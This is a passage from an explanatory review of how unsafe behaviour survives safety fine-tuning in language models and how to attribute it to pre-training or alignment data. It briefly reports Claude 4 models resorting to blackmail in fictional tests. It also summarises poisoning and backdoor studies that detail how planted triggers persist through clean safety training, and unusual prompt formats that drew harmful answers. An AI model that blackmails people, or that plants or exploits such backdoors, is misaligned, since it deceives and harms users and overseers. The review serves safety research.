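# Unsafe behaviour that survives safety fine-tuning, and how to tell whether it came from pre-training or from alignment data

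## How a model is trained, and what it means to say where an output came from

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, some of it harmful. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and act well.

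*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems, concluded that models still hold undesirable knowledge and capabilities after safety fine-tuning. Retention is the survival of unsafe knowledge or tendencies that the model had before safety fine-tuning.

Unsafe behaviour may be retained from pre-training, or the alignment data may have taught it. Alignment data means the examples, preference pairs and reward signals that developers use in safety fine-tuning. Researchers have documented both sources. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models in fictional test scenarios largely to gaps in safety training, which let the models fall back on patterns from pre-training. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by contrast, preference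 training led the open model OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests that it had refused one stage earlier. The source affects the repair, because developers can correct bad preference pairs and rerun that stage in days, whereas a fault in the pre-training text may require a new model or much broader safety training.

### The training stages

In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses this as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose whole training process is public. These models were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained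 on 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, and then on 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text they can handle. The result is a base model, which has had no instruction or safety training. Suppose a user asks it for a fraudulent email that imitates a bank. The base model treats the request as a text to continue. Its corpus contained real frauds, warnings about fraud, and forum threads in which one person asks for such an email and others scold them, so it gives each of those continuations some probability.

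Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training objective as pre-training, but on different data. Developers pair requests x with example responses y, and training maximises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the response. For the fraud request, the example response is a polite refusal. After enough such examples, the model is most likely to begin its reply with the opening words of a refusal. SFT makes the fraudulent email less likely only by making the refusal more likely, since no SFT example marks the email as bad.

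Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies that missing contrast. It trains on pairs of responses to one request, with one response marked as preferred. The team behind *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) built its pairs from the model's own output: it sampled three answers to each harmful prompt, added a refusal that a special instruction had forced, and formed a pair wherever it had both a natural refusal (preferred) and an unsafe answer (rejected). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the DPO loss is

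−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen earlier copy of it, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the new model back. Training widens the gap between the refusal and the fraudulent email, relative to where the gap stood at the start. The labels carry all the moral content here. Swap them, and identical mathematics trains the model to write the email.

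*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, shows SFT and DPO having different effects. After SFT on human-checked data, a model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO reduced that to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The researchers interpret this as SFT teaching the model how to refuse and DPO teaching it when. The result comes from one language and one data set, and the split may be less clean elsewhere.

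In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from example answers. A reward signal scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. For the fraud request, a safety classifier would reward the refusals among the sampled answers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that developers typically add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. DPO derives from an objective with the same penalty, so both methods are designed to keep the new model close to its earlier version.

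Real pipelines are less orderly than this sequence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a little SFT, then reinforcement learning, then fresh SFT on the best outputs of the model at that stage, then reinforcement learning again. Training a model on its own outputs makes it harder to say where a behaviour came from, because a behaviour learned in pre-training can re-enter as post-training data.

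### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can produce, and its disposition, which many papers call propensity, is what it tends to produce in a given situation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formalises the difference mathematically. In its framework, more capability always raises the chance of success, whereas a propensity has an ideal range, and a model can fail by having too much or too little of it. The paper gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which have expected values of $10, $15 and $5. A model that can easily calculate these values can still choose badly because it is too cautious or too willing to take risks.

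The same is true of refusal. The Hausa model that turned away 40.5% of harmless prompts refused too often, and a model that writes the fraudulent email refuses too little. Neither result measures whether the model can write the email. Anwar and colleagues cite several experiments in which a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost a skill, but special prompting or a little further training quickly restored it. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning sometimes adds capabilities, so pre-training is the main but not the only source of what a model can do.

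Most safety tests measure a model's disposition, or how it tends to respond. The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. For example, 30 harmful answers to 200 prompts give a rate of 15%. Models sample their answers at random, so the rate depends on how answers are counted. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, drew eight answers per prompt and found that many prompts that had produced a harmful answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. A high attack success rate therefore does not show that safety training had no effect. Because the rate measures disposition, a low one is also weak evidence about what knowledge remains in the model.

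When a model writes a fraudulent bank email, both stages of training contribute. Pre-training supplied the knowledge of how banks write and how frauds work, and post-training determined whether the model uses that knowledge when a user asks. The email may therefore have come from both pre-training and the alignment data, and a more precise answer requires defining "came from".

### Three meanings of "this came from pre-training"

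It may mean that the earlier model would have said much the same. To check this by model comparison, researchers run the unsafe response through the model before and after a training stage and compare the two sets of predictions. The usual measure is KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution over next tokens lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)],

summed over every possible next token t. Imagine that only two openings were possible, a refusal and a compliant one. The fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%; the earlier model gave them 50% each. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the earlier one is then 0.37 in natural logarithms, and identical predictions would give 0. (The order matters: measured the other way round, the figure is 0.51.) Pathmanathan and Huang average this quantity over all positions in the prompt and response. A low average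 means that fine-tuning barely moved the model's predictions on that particular text. The method needs two checkpoints and no training data at all, which makes it cheap, and also means that it cannot point to any text as the cause.

Saying where an output came from can also mean that particular training texts made it more probable. Tracing outputs to training texts in this sense is called data attribution. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which estimates how a model's predictions would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight in training. To check such estimates, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on a corpus with and without the sentences that carried a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and then tested whether influence scores picked out those sentences. The high-scoring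 examples were relevant on average, but they did not always carry the property.

In the strictest sense, saying that a behaviour came from certain data means that it would have been different had the data been different. A retraining test checks this directly. Researchers change or remove the suspected data, train the model again, and see whether the behaviour changes. This can take a lot of compute, especially when the data is from pre-training. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) studied a single 194-token passage, and even that required pre-training runs that were identical except for one row of one batch. Pre-training Olmo 3's larger model, including the follow-up phases, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, while post-training took roughly nine days. Researchers can rerun a preference-training stage but can almost never rerun the pre-training of a large model, so claims that attribute a behaviour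 to alignment data tend to rest on stronger tests than claims that attribute it to pre-training.

We can ask the same counterfactual question about a whole training stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect as the difference between how the final model behaves and how it would have behaved without that stage's updates but with all the others. This is stage attribution, and the paper approximates the effect mathematically to avoid retraining the model. Removing pre-training entirely is uninformative, because a chatbot without it could not write a sentence. It is more useful to ask how the model would behave if it had been pre-trained on different data.

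### How the answers can disagree

An invented case shows how much these meanings can differ. A pre-training corpus contains a forum's collection of fraudulent emails and a near-copy of it from another site. The alignment data contains thousands of refusals. Through a labelling mistake, it also contains 500 preference pairs in which the request describes a fraudulent email as an exercise for bank staff and the preferred answer contains the email. When a user phrases the request that way, the finished model writes the email in 40% of samples. The base model did so in 60%, in nearly the same words. The developer, who has an unlimited budget, then retrains the model without parts of the data.

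| Training data | Samples containing the email |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40% |
| Without the forum collection | 39% |
| Without the near-copy | 39% |
| Without either collection | 5% |
| Without the 500 mislabelled pairs | 4% |

Model comparison points to pre-training, because the base model would have written almost the same email. Data attribution across the corpus ranks the forum collection near the top. Yet retraining without that collection changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same thing from the near-copy. Retraining without the mislabelled pairs almost eliminates the behaviour. These findings are all correct. The wording came from the corpus, and the exception to the refusal rule survived because of the mislabelled pairs.

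Shares of blame need not sum to 100% either. Removing both collections eliminates 35 of the 40 percentage points, or about 88% of the behaviour, and removing the pairs eliminates 36 points, or 90%. These shares total well over 100% because the email requires both the knowledge and the exception, so removing either one stops it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that in epidemiology, too, the fractions of a disease attributable to several exposures can sum to more than 100%. Separate shares can also sum to less than the combined effect. Removing either collection alone eliminates only one point, while removing both eliminates 35.

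The standard practice of adding up influence scores hides this. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even when training on both has little more effect than training on one. The effects of individual examples add up in the approximation, but not when the model is actually retrained.

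This kind of disagreement also occurs in real models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select the 2.5% of SFT data expected to affect how readily four open models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They retrained the models after either deleting those examples or doubling their weight, but the effects were erratic and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples moved behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and they saw a similar contrast for safety refusals. The influence scores had identified examples that could be edited to change the behaviour, which does not mean that the behaviour would disappear without them.

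### Two uses of "base model"

The phrase "base model" is confusing because papers use it in two senses. In the strict sense, it means a model that has had only pre-training. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating such models, uses it this way. Many papers also use it for whatever model their own experiment began with. A safer term for that is "starting checkpoint", which means the saved model from which a particular training stage began, whether or not it had already had instruction training.

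Pathmanathan and Huang's study attributes unsafe responses to the "base" model, but its starting checkpoints were Qwen-2.5-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it, which their developers had already post-trained. A close match between an unsafe response and one of these checkpoints shows that the behaviour predates the new safety training, but not whether it came from pre-training or from the developer's post-training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from Qwen3-14B Base. The researchers did not use the official post-trained version because they could not have reproduced its post-training.

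Even a true base model may have seen assistant-style text. Many developers now add mid-training, an intermediate phase on more specialised data. Under the working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), this data often includes instructions and answers. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's base model training to prepare the model for post-training. In a controlled pair of runs in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), making instruction data just 7% of the mix late in pre-training added about 7 points on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Anyone can look up what went into Olmo 3's base model, but most developers of open-weight models publish the weights without the training data, so outsiders who compare a chatbot with its "base" often cannot tell how much assistant training that base had already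 received.

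## What theory predicts about how much safety fine-tuning changes

Preference training trades reward against drift from the starting checkpoint, and the exact solution to this trade-off gives the share of the checkpoint's behaviour that should survive. A separate argument, based on how the training signal varies along a response, explains why safety fine-tuning might change little beyond the first few words. The mathematics does not support the conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that alignment can never change harmful knowledge from pre-training.

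### The optimum under a KL penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the objective behind both DPO and reinforcement learning from human preferences. For a prompt x, a reward r(x, y) scores each possible response y, and training looks for the model π that maximises

Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β D(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting checkpoint, β sets the weight of the penalty, as in the DPO loss, and D is the KL divergence, here summed over whole responses instead of single tokens.

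*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof of the solution. Writing out the divergence turns the objective into

−β Σ π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / ( π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

The terms π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) are positive but do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), produces a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

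The objective now equals β log Z(x) − β D(π‖π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. The model that maximizes the objective is therefore π*, which multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every response that the starting checkpoint could give keeps a nonzero probability. A heavier penalty keeps the model closer to that checkpoint. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that removing the penalty leads to pure reward maximisation, but still only among responses that the starting checkpoint could give. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes the same point for bounded rewards, that this kind of training reweights the responses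 the starting checkpoint could already give and adds no new ones.

Under the formula, two harmful responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probability, because training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Any harmful text that remains after training should therefore resemble the starting checkpoint's harmful text. The theory predicts this resemblance even when the text remains because of faulty alignment data, so the resemblance doesn't rule out that cause.

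### A worked example

Suppose that a starting checkpoint complies with a harmful prompt with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.4. Training uses β = 0.2, with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The refusal's weight becomes 0.4 × exp(1/0.2) ≈ 59.4, while compliance keeps a weight of 0.6. After dividing by the total, the optimal policy still complies about 1% of the time. Eliminating that 1% would make the training objective worse, because it would add 0.010 to the expected reward but 0.012 to the penalty.

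For a prompt unlike anything in the alignment data, the learned reward gap might be only 0.2. The weights are then 0.4 × exp(1) ≈ 1.09 for refusal and 0.6 for compliance, so compliance falls only from 60% to 36%. The same small gap would matter much less in a model that complied 5% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Learned reward gap | Compliance, if it started at 60% | Compliance, if it started at 5% |
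|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.04% |

Both models end up at 1% or less on prompts that the alignment data covers well, but on prompts it covers poorly, the model does what it would have done before safety fine-tuning. This matches Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for Claude's blackmail in test scenarios.

The alignment data can also cause a small gap. In the invented bank email example, the rate fell only from 60% to 40% because some pairs were mislabelled. With β at 0.2, that drop corresponds to a gap of 0.16. A prompt that the alignment data never covered could produce the same figure, so the formula does not show why the gap is small.

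Real training differs from this idealised picture. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as π₀, so the "earlier tendencies" include whatever the model learned in SFT. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all prompts. How much of the gap carries over to an unfamiliar prompt depends on how training generalises, which the formula does not describe.

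DPO has the same optimum only if human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards. If a refusal's reward is higher by 1, raters choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 0.2, they choose it 55%. If the labels favour the refusal every time, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the result depends on when the developer stops training. Plain SFT has no KL penalty, so only the limited amount of training keeps the model near its starting point.

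### Why the change may concentrate in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues observed that safety fine-tuning changes a model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response, a pattern called shallow alignment. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace this pattern to a tendency that models learn in pre-training. If a response begins as a refusal, even a model without safety training will usually continue refusing, and if it begins as compliance, models continue complying. They formalize this tendency as autoregressive consistency, which requires that for any small number ε, there is a position after which the model gives each next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε.

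Safety fine-tuning gives late positions in a response little training signal. In SFT, each example pushes up the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.02 and a word near the end has a probability of 0.99, the pushes are 0.98 and 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that this pattern persists over many steps of SFT or DPO, which leaves late predictions close to those of the starting checkpoint.

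The proof depends on two assumptions that real training may not meet. The first is that the model is nearly certain of late tokens. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where a late token still receives half of the maximum training signal. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, and point out that many wordings of the same refusal share the probability. Much of the late signal may therefore teach phrasing, but their theorem does not cover that case. The second assumption is that the learning rate is capped in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, which limits how far the parameters can move however long training lasts.

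In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI-26), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a less formal explanation. They argue that gradients weaken at late positions because those tokens depend on a longer context, while early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive signals from many parts of the loss. Position alone cannot be the full explanation, because pre-training uses the same token-by-token loss and models still learn to predict late tokens well.

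To find where safety training remains incomplete, Bach and colleagues look for "base-favoured tokens", which the base model considers more probable than the aligned model does. They counted about 45 such tokens at early positions in harmful contexts and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. These counts are hard to interpret because probabilities sum to 1, so any two models that differ will each favour some tokens more than the other does. The comparison also paired the Llama-3.1-8B base model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is from a different release. Most of the frequent tokens were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting, which are poor evidence of surviving harmful knowledge. However, penalising base-favoured tokens during generation cut harmful completions from 47.5% to 0.2% in one test where the response began harmfully, so the overall difference between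 the two models matters for safety even if the individual tokens look innocuous.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) studies training that minimises expected harm with a KL penalty. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the training signal at position t is the covariance between hₜ and the score function, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen token more likely. This covariance is zero if the choice of token doesn't change the expected harm. Training therefore provides no signal for reducing harm after the last position that still affects it, which Young calls the harm horizon.

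How early that horizon falls is an empirical question. In the worked example, expected harm is 0.6 before the response begins. If the first token determines whether the response is harmful, expected harm moves to 1 or 0 and later tokens don't change it. But suppose a fifth of the responses that begin by complying later turn into refusals. The first token then accounts for only 62% of the variance in harm and later positions for the other 38%, so training can act on them too. Young's analysis also assumes a single prompt and a known measure of harm, whereas developers train on many prompts with an estimated reward.

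All positions share parameters, so changing early predictions can also shift late ones as a side effect. Young proves that these shifts are uncorrelated with harm. A measured difference late in a response therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to stop partway through harmful text.

### When training reaches later positions

Both gradient arguments concern ordinary training on complete refusals or complete responses. Developers can instead train a model on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The starting checkpoint assigns that switch a low probability, so the training signal is strong at that point in the response.

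Young analyses a penalty for failing to turn back from a harmful response, and finds that it raises the log-odds of turning back by exactly the size of the penalty. If the starting checkpoint would turn back 1% of the time at some position, a penalty of 5 raises this to 60%. The penalty needed to reach a given rate grows as the original probability shrinks, so turning back may be hard to teach when a response is already deep into harmful text.

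Lyu and colleagues tested recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When a response already contained 25 tokens of harmful text, the model produced a harmful answer in 75% of cases after ordinary refusal training and in 4% after recovery training. With 100 harmful tokens, the rates were 84% and 21%. The training helped much less when the harmful text appeared in the middle of a refusal, which its examples had not included. This is the same coverage problem as in the worked example, except that the training data lacked certain positions in a response rather than certain prompts.

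Training on reasoning also shifts where in the output the change occurs. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a conversation before it replies. The divergence caused by training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that records the decision, and then fades, so safety training can alter more than the first few tokens. This agrees with Young's more general result that the change should concentrate wherever the model decides between a harmful and a harmless response.

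### The superficial safety alignment hypothesis

Safety fine-tuning may teach a model little more than when to refuse. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that when a model can already carry out malicious requests, safety alignment teaches it to choose correctly between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. They treat the choice as a binary classification.

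Li and Kim's proposal narrows the earlier superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, which holds that models learn almost all their knowledge in pre-training and that alignment teaches them which style of response to use. That broader hypothesis is hard to test because a model that fails at a mathematics problem may lack the knowledge or may only be failing to organise its answer. Li and Kim avoid this ambiguity by considering only models that can already do the harmful task, but they therefore have to assume that the knowledge was there at the start.

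Li and Kim compared the internal states of three Llama models, with and without safety training, as they processed a harmful request alone, the request followed by the start of a refusal, and the request followed by the start of a compliant answer. In the safety-trained versions, the internal states for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal. In the versions without safety training, they were closer to those for the compliant answer. The hypothesis predicts this result, but Li and Kim call the evidence "necessary but not enough", since safety training may also make subtler changes. As a remedy, they suggest that a model could reassess whether to refuse or comply at every step of its response, not just in the first few tokens.

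### Is harmful pre-trained knowledge beyond the reach of alignment?

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training changes how often a model uses its existing capabilities, so a suitable trigger can bring suppressed ones back. The KL-penalised optimum is compatible with this view, although the paper's argument rests partly on extending findings about reasoning tasks to safety. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own framework, that for any behaviour with a probability above zero, some prompt can bring it out, and that longer prompts can do so more reliably. This result concerns deliberate attacks and does not estimate how often ordinary prompts would produce the behaviour.

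Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, make a much stronger claim. They call harmful knowledge from pre-training "indelible" and argue that alignment can only create local "safety regions" around it. They begin from the fact that alignment data covers far fewer kinds of input than the pre-training corpus does. Outside that coverage, they argue, the gradient of the alignment loss vanishes. They conclude that on an unfamiliar prompt the finished model follows

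P(y|x) = P_pre(y|x) exp(−γD(x, y)),

where P_pre is the pre-trained model, D measures departure from it, and γ sets the weight of that penalty. The term that favours safe responses has disappeared.

Safety training does leave some prompts uncovered, but the step about gradients does not show that behaviour on those prompts stays the same. Developers compute the gradient from training prompts, but the parameters they update with it apply to every prompt, so training can change the model's behaviour on a prompt even when no example corrects it directly. Lian and colleagues set the safety term to zero for all unfamiliar prompts, which assumes that refusal never generalises to them. In the worked example, this fixes the learned gap at 0, when it might be 0.2 or 0.8.

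Another problem with the formula for unfamiliar prompts is that its "probabilities" need not add up to 1, because the proof replaces the normalising total with 1. If the pre-trained model gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the penalty γD is 0.1 for both, the new values add up to 0.90. Since D cannot be negative, the sum reaches 1 only when the penalty is zero for every response the model could give. The finished model would then be identical to the pre-trained one on that prompt, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

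Lian and colleagues also derive a minimum risk for unfamiliar prompts. It is ½(R₀ − γΔΩ), where R₀ is the pre-trained model's risk, Δ limits how far the parameters have moved, and Ω is the size of the regularisation gradient. This minimum falls to zero once γΔΩ is as large as R₀, so the bound does not show that the risk is permanent. The proof of their upper bound for familiar prompts states Jensen's inequality correctly but then applies it in the wrong direction.

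Their experiments are better evidence than their theorems. Using prompts outside the usual chat format, they obtained harmful answers to every test request from 19 of 23 models, and to 79% of requests from the most resistant one. The models' safety training clearly generalised poorly to unusual formats. But the method could try several variations of a prompt until one worked, so a score of 100% does not mean a model complied every time. They also tested only finished models, so their results cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of later stages.

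The mathematics shows only that training under a KL penalty never reduces a response's probability to exactly zero. This holds for every response, harmful or not, and would hold even if the pre-training data contained no harmful text, because a language model assigns some probability to every string of tokens. The remaining probability can be tiny. If raters prefer the refusal 99% of the time, the reward gap is about 4.6, and the probability of compliance in the worked example falls below one in a billion. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that reward gap carries over to unfamiliar prompts, and whether models show elasticity, the proposed tendency to return towards their pre-trained behaviour under further training.

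## Experiments that control what a model learned before safety training

Researchers cannot determine from theory how much of an earlier behaviour a round of safety training removes, but they can measure it by planting a behaviour themselves. They train a model to do something specific, apply clean safety training, and compare the result with a model that differs only in never having learned the behaviour. Any difference beyond chance must come from the planted data. However, a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to remove than tendencies a model learns from ordinary web text.

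### Behaviours planted in pre-training data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, after altering 0.1% of the text. The altered documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant, and each model learned one of four behaviours. Three of them (writing gibberish, repeating the prompt and complying with harmful requests) depended on a trigger, a string of characters that activates the behaviour. The fourth, holding false beliefs or preferring certain products, needed no trigger. Every model then went through ordinary SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety.

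Compliance with harmful requests did not survive safety training. Even with the trigger in the prompt, the altered models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean ones did. This result matters most for the question of retention, because compliance is the only one of the four behaviours that safety training directly targets. The other three persisted. Some models wrote gibberish after the trigger on up to 100% of prompts, and this behaviour survived even when the researchers altered only 0.001% of the text.

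What the alignment data covered probably explains much of the difference. The planted compliance chats and the safety examples both drew on HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, so the alignment data taught good responses to the kind of request found in the planted chats. It contained no examples that corrected a model for writing gibberish after a trigger.

The negative result has two weaknesses. First, Zhang and colleagues checked the base models only by inspecting sample outputs, so the models may never have reliably learned to comply during pre-training. Second, the trigger still affected the finished models, which often produced incoherent text after it. The models had only about 5% of the training of a full OLMo run, and the researchers suspect that they were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A stronger model might retain the behaviour. In the earlier Sleeper Agents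 experiments, Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviours could survive safety training, but they had planted them by fine-tuning rather than during pre-training.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the evidence that planted behaviours persist. It found that the number of altered documents matters more than their share of the corpus. About 250 documents planted a gibberish response in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. Further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened another planted behaviour, switching from English to German. The study planted compliance with harmful requests only during fine-tuning, and it did not test whether behaviours from pre-training survive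 realistic safety training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pre-training corpus to teach models to take one fixed harmful action whenever a certain cue appeared. They then applied clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model took the action in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After all three stages, the figure was 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Models trained without the altered documents never took the action.

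Because any success in 32 attempts counts, 92.7% is compatible with an average rate of only 8% per response. Persistence also depended heavily on details such as the cue. With a different cue, the largest model's final figure was 10.5%.

The form of the planted documents mattered even more. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how the model was expected to behave. When the documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample dialogues, the figure was 3.2%. Zhang and colleagues planted compliance through dialogues, so they may have used the weaker method. However, Hu and colleagues planted a fixed string of text, and they leave open whether more flexible behaviour would last as well. Compliance with harmful requests is flexible because each request needs a different answer.

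Clean training can also remove a behaviour that a model had clearly learned. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), altering 2% of the SFT examples produced a behaviour that the trigger activated more than 90% of the time. After clean DPO, a reward model scored a 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses similarly with and without the trigger.

### Traces behind equally safe behaviour

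A model that no longer shows a behaviour may still differ internally from one that never learned it. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 prompts, each with a safe and a harmful response. They trained one copy of each model with SFT on the safe responses only, and another with SFT on the harmful responses and then on the safe ones. After training, both copies gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

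To compare the copies internally, the team used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers h for the current position. The researchers estimate a matrix J for each layer, which approximates how a small change in h would affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 samples of ordinary text. The lens then computes

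scores = U · norm(J h),

where norm is the model's usual final rescaling step and U converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

A second language model judged each token in the readout without being told which copy had produced it. It first assessed whether the token named a concrete concept relevant to the request, and then what role the concept played. Harmful goals and the means of achieving them counted as hazardous, but words about recognising or preventing harm did not. For example, "credentials" counted as hazardous for a request about unauthorised access to an account.

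The team averaged the counts over 800 prompts, four positions in each response, and the layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the network. At 4 billion parameters, the copy with earlier harmful training had 0.106 more hazardous concepts per readout, or about one extra in every nine lists of 20. The gap peaked at 0.255 near the middle of the network. The average gap was about 0.07 at the other two model sizes. Across eight types of hazard and three model sizes, the copy with earlier harmful training had more hazardous concepts in 21 of 24 comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, it had fewer for cyber abuse and for abuse that targets people's identity.

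Human annotators checked 700 pairs of prompts and candidate words. An annotator confirmed 107 of the 110 explicit hazard terms that the judging model had marked as concretely harmful. This supports the relevance judgments, but the audit did not test the separate judgments about each word's role.

The size of the gap also depends on the lens, so it is less certain than the direction of the effect. In a check on one training run per model size, the team removed the matrix J and read the intermediate states directly. The gap disappeared at 0.5 billion parameters and was 0.052 at 4 billion. With one shared matrix for both copies, the gap at 4 billion was 0.302.

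Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on harmful examples to see how quickly harmful answers came back. Each cell below gives two HarmBench attack success rates, first for the copy that had received only safety training, then for the copy with earlier harmful training.

| Parameters | Before retraining | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.2% / 0.4% | 18.5% / 25.4% | 26.7% / 29.6% |
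| 4 billion | 0.2% / 0.0% | 32.9% / 44.8% | 40.7% / 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 47.3% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

Harmful behaviour returned faster in the copies with earlier harmful training. The difference was clearest at 4 billion parameters, where these copies had a lead of about 12 points that disappeared by 800 examples. At 7 billion parameters, their four-point lead after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between training runs.

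The experiment gives limited evidence about pre-training, because the team used fine-tuning to make the model harmful. The safety training was also light. It used batches of 64, so one pass through 1,000 examples took about 16 parameter updates, while the harmful training used batches of 4 and took 250 updates. More safety training might have removed more of the trace.

Retraining also used the same 1,000 harmful examples, so one copy was relearning material it had already seen. The design lacks a third copy given 1,000 harmless examples instead, which would show how much of the gap comes from extra training of any kind. A hazardous word in the readout also does not show that the model was inclined to use it, since a model may need to represent a danger in order to refuse.

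### Elasticity

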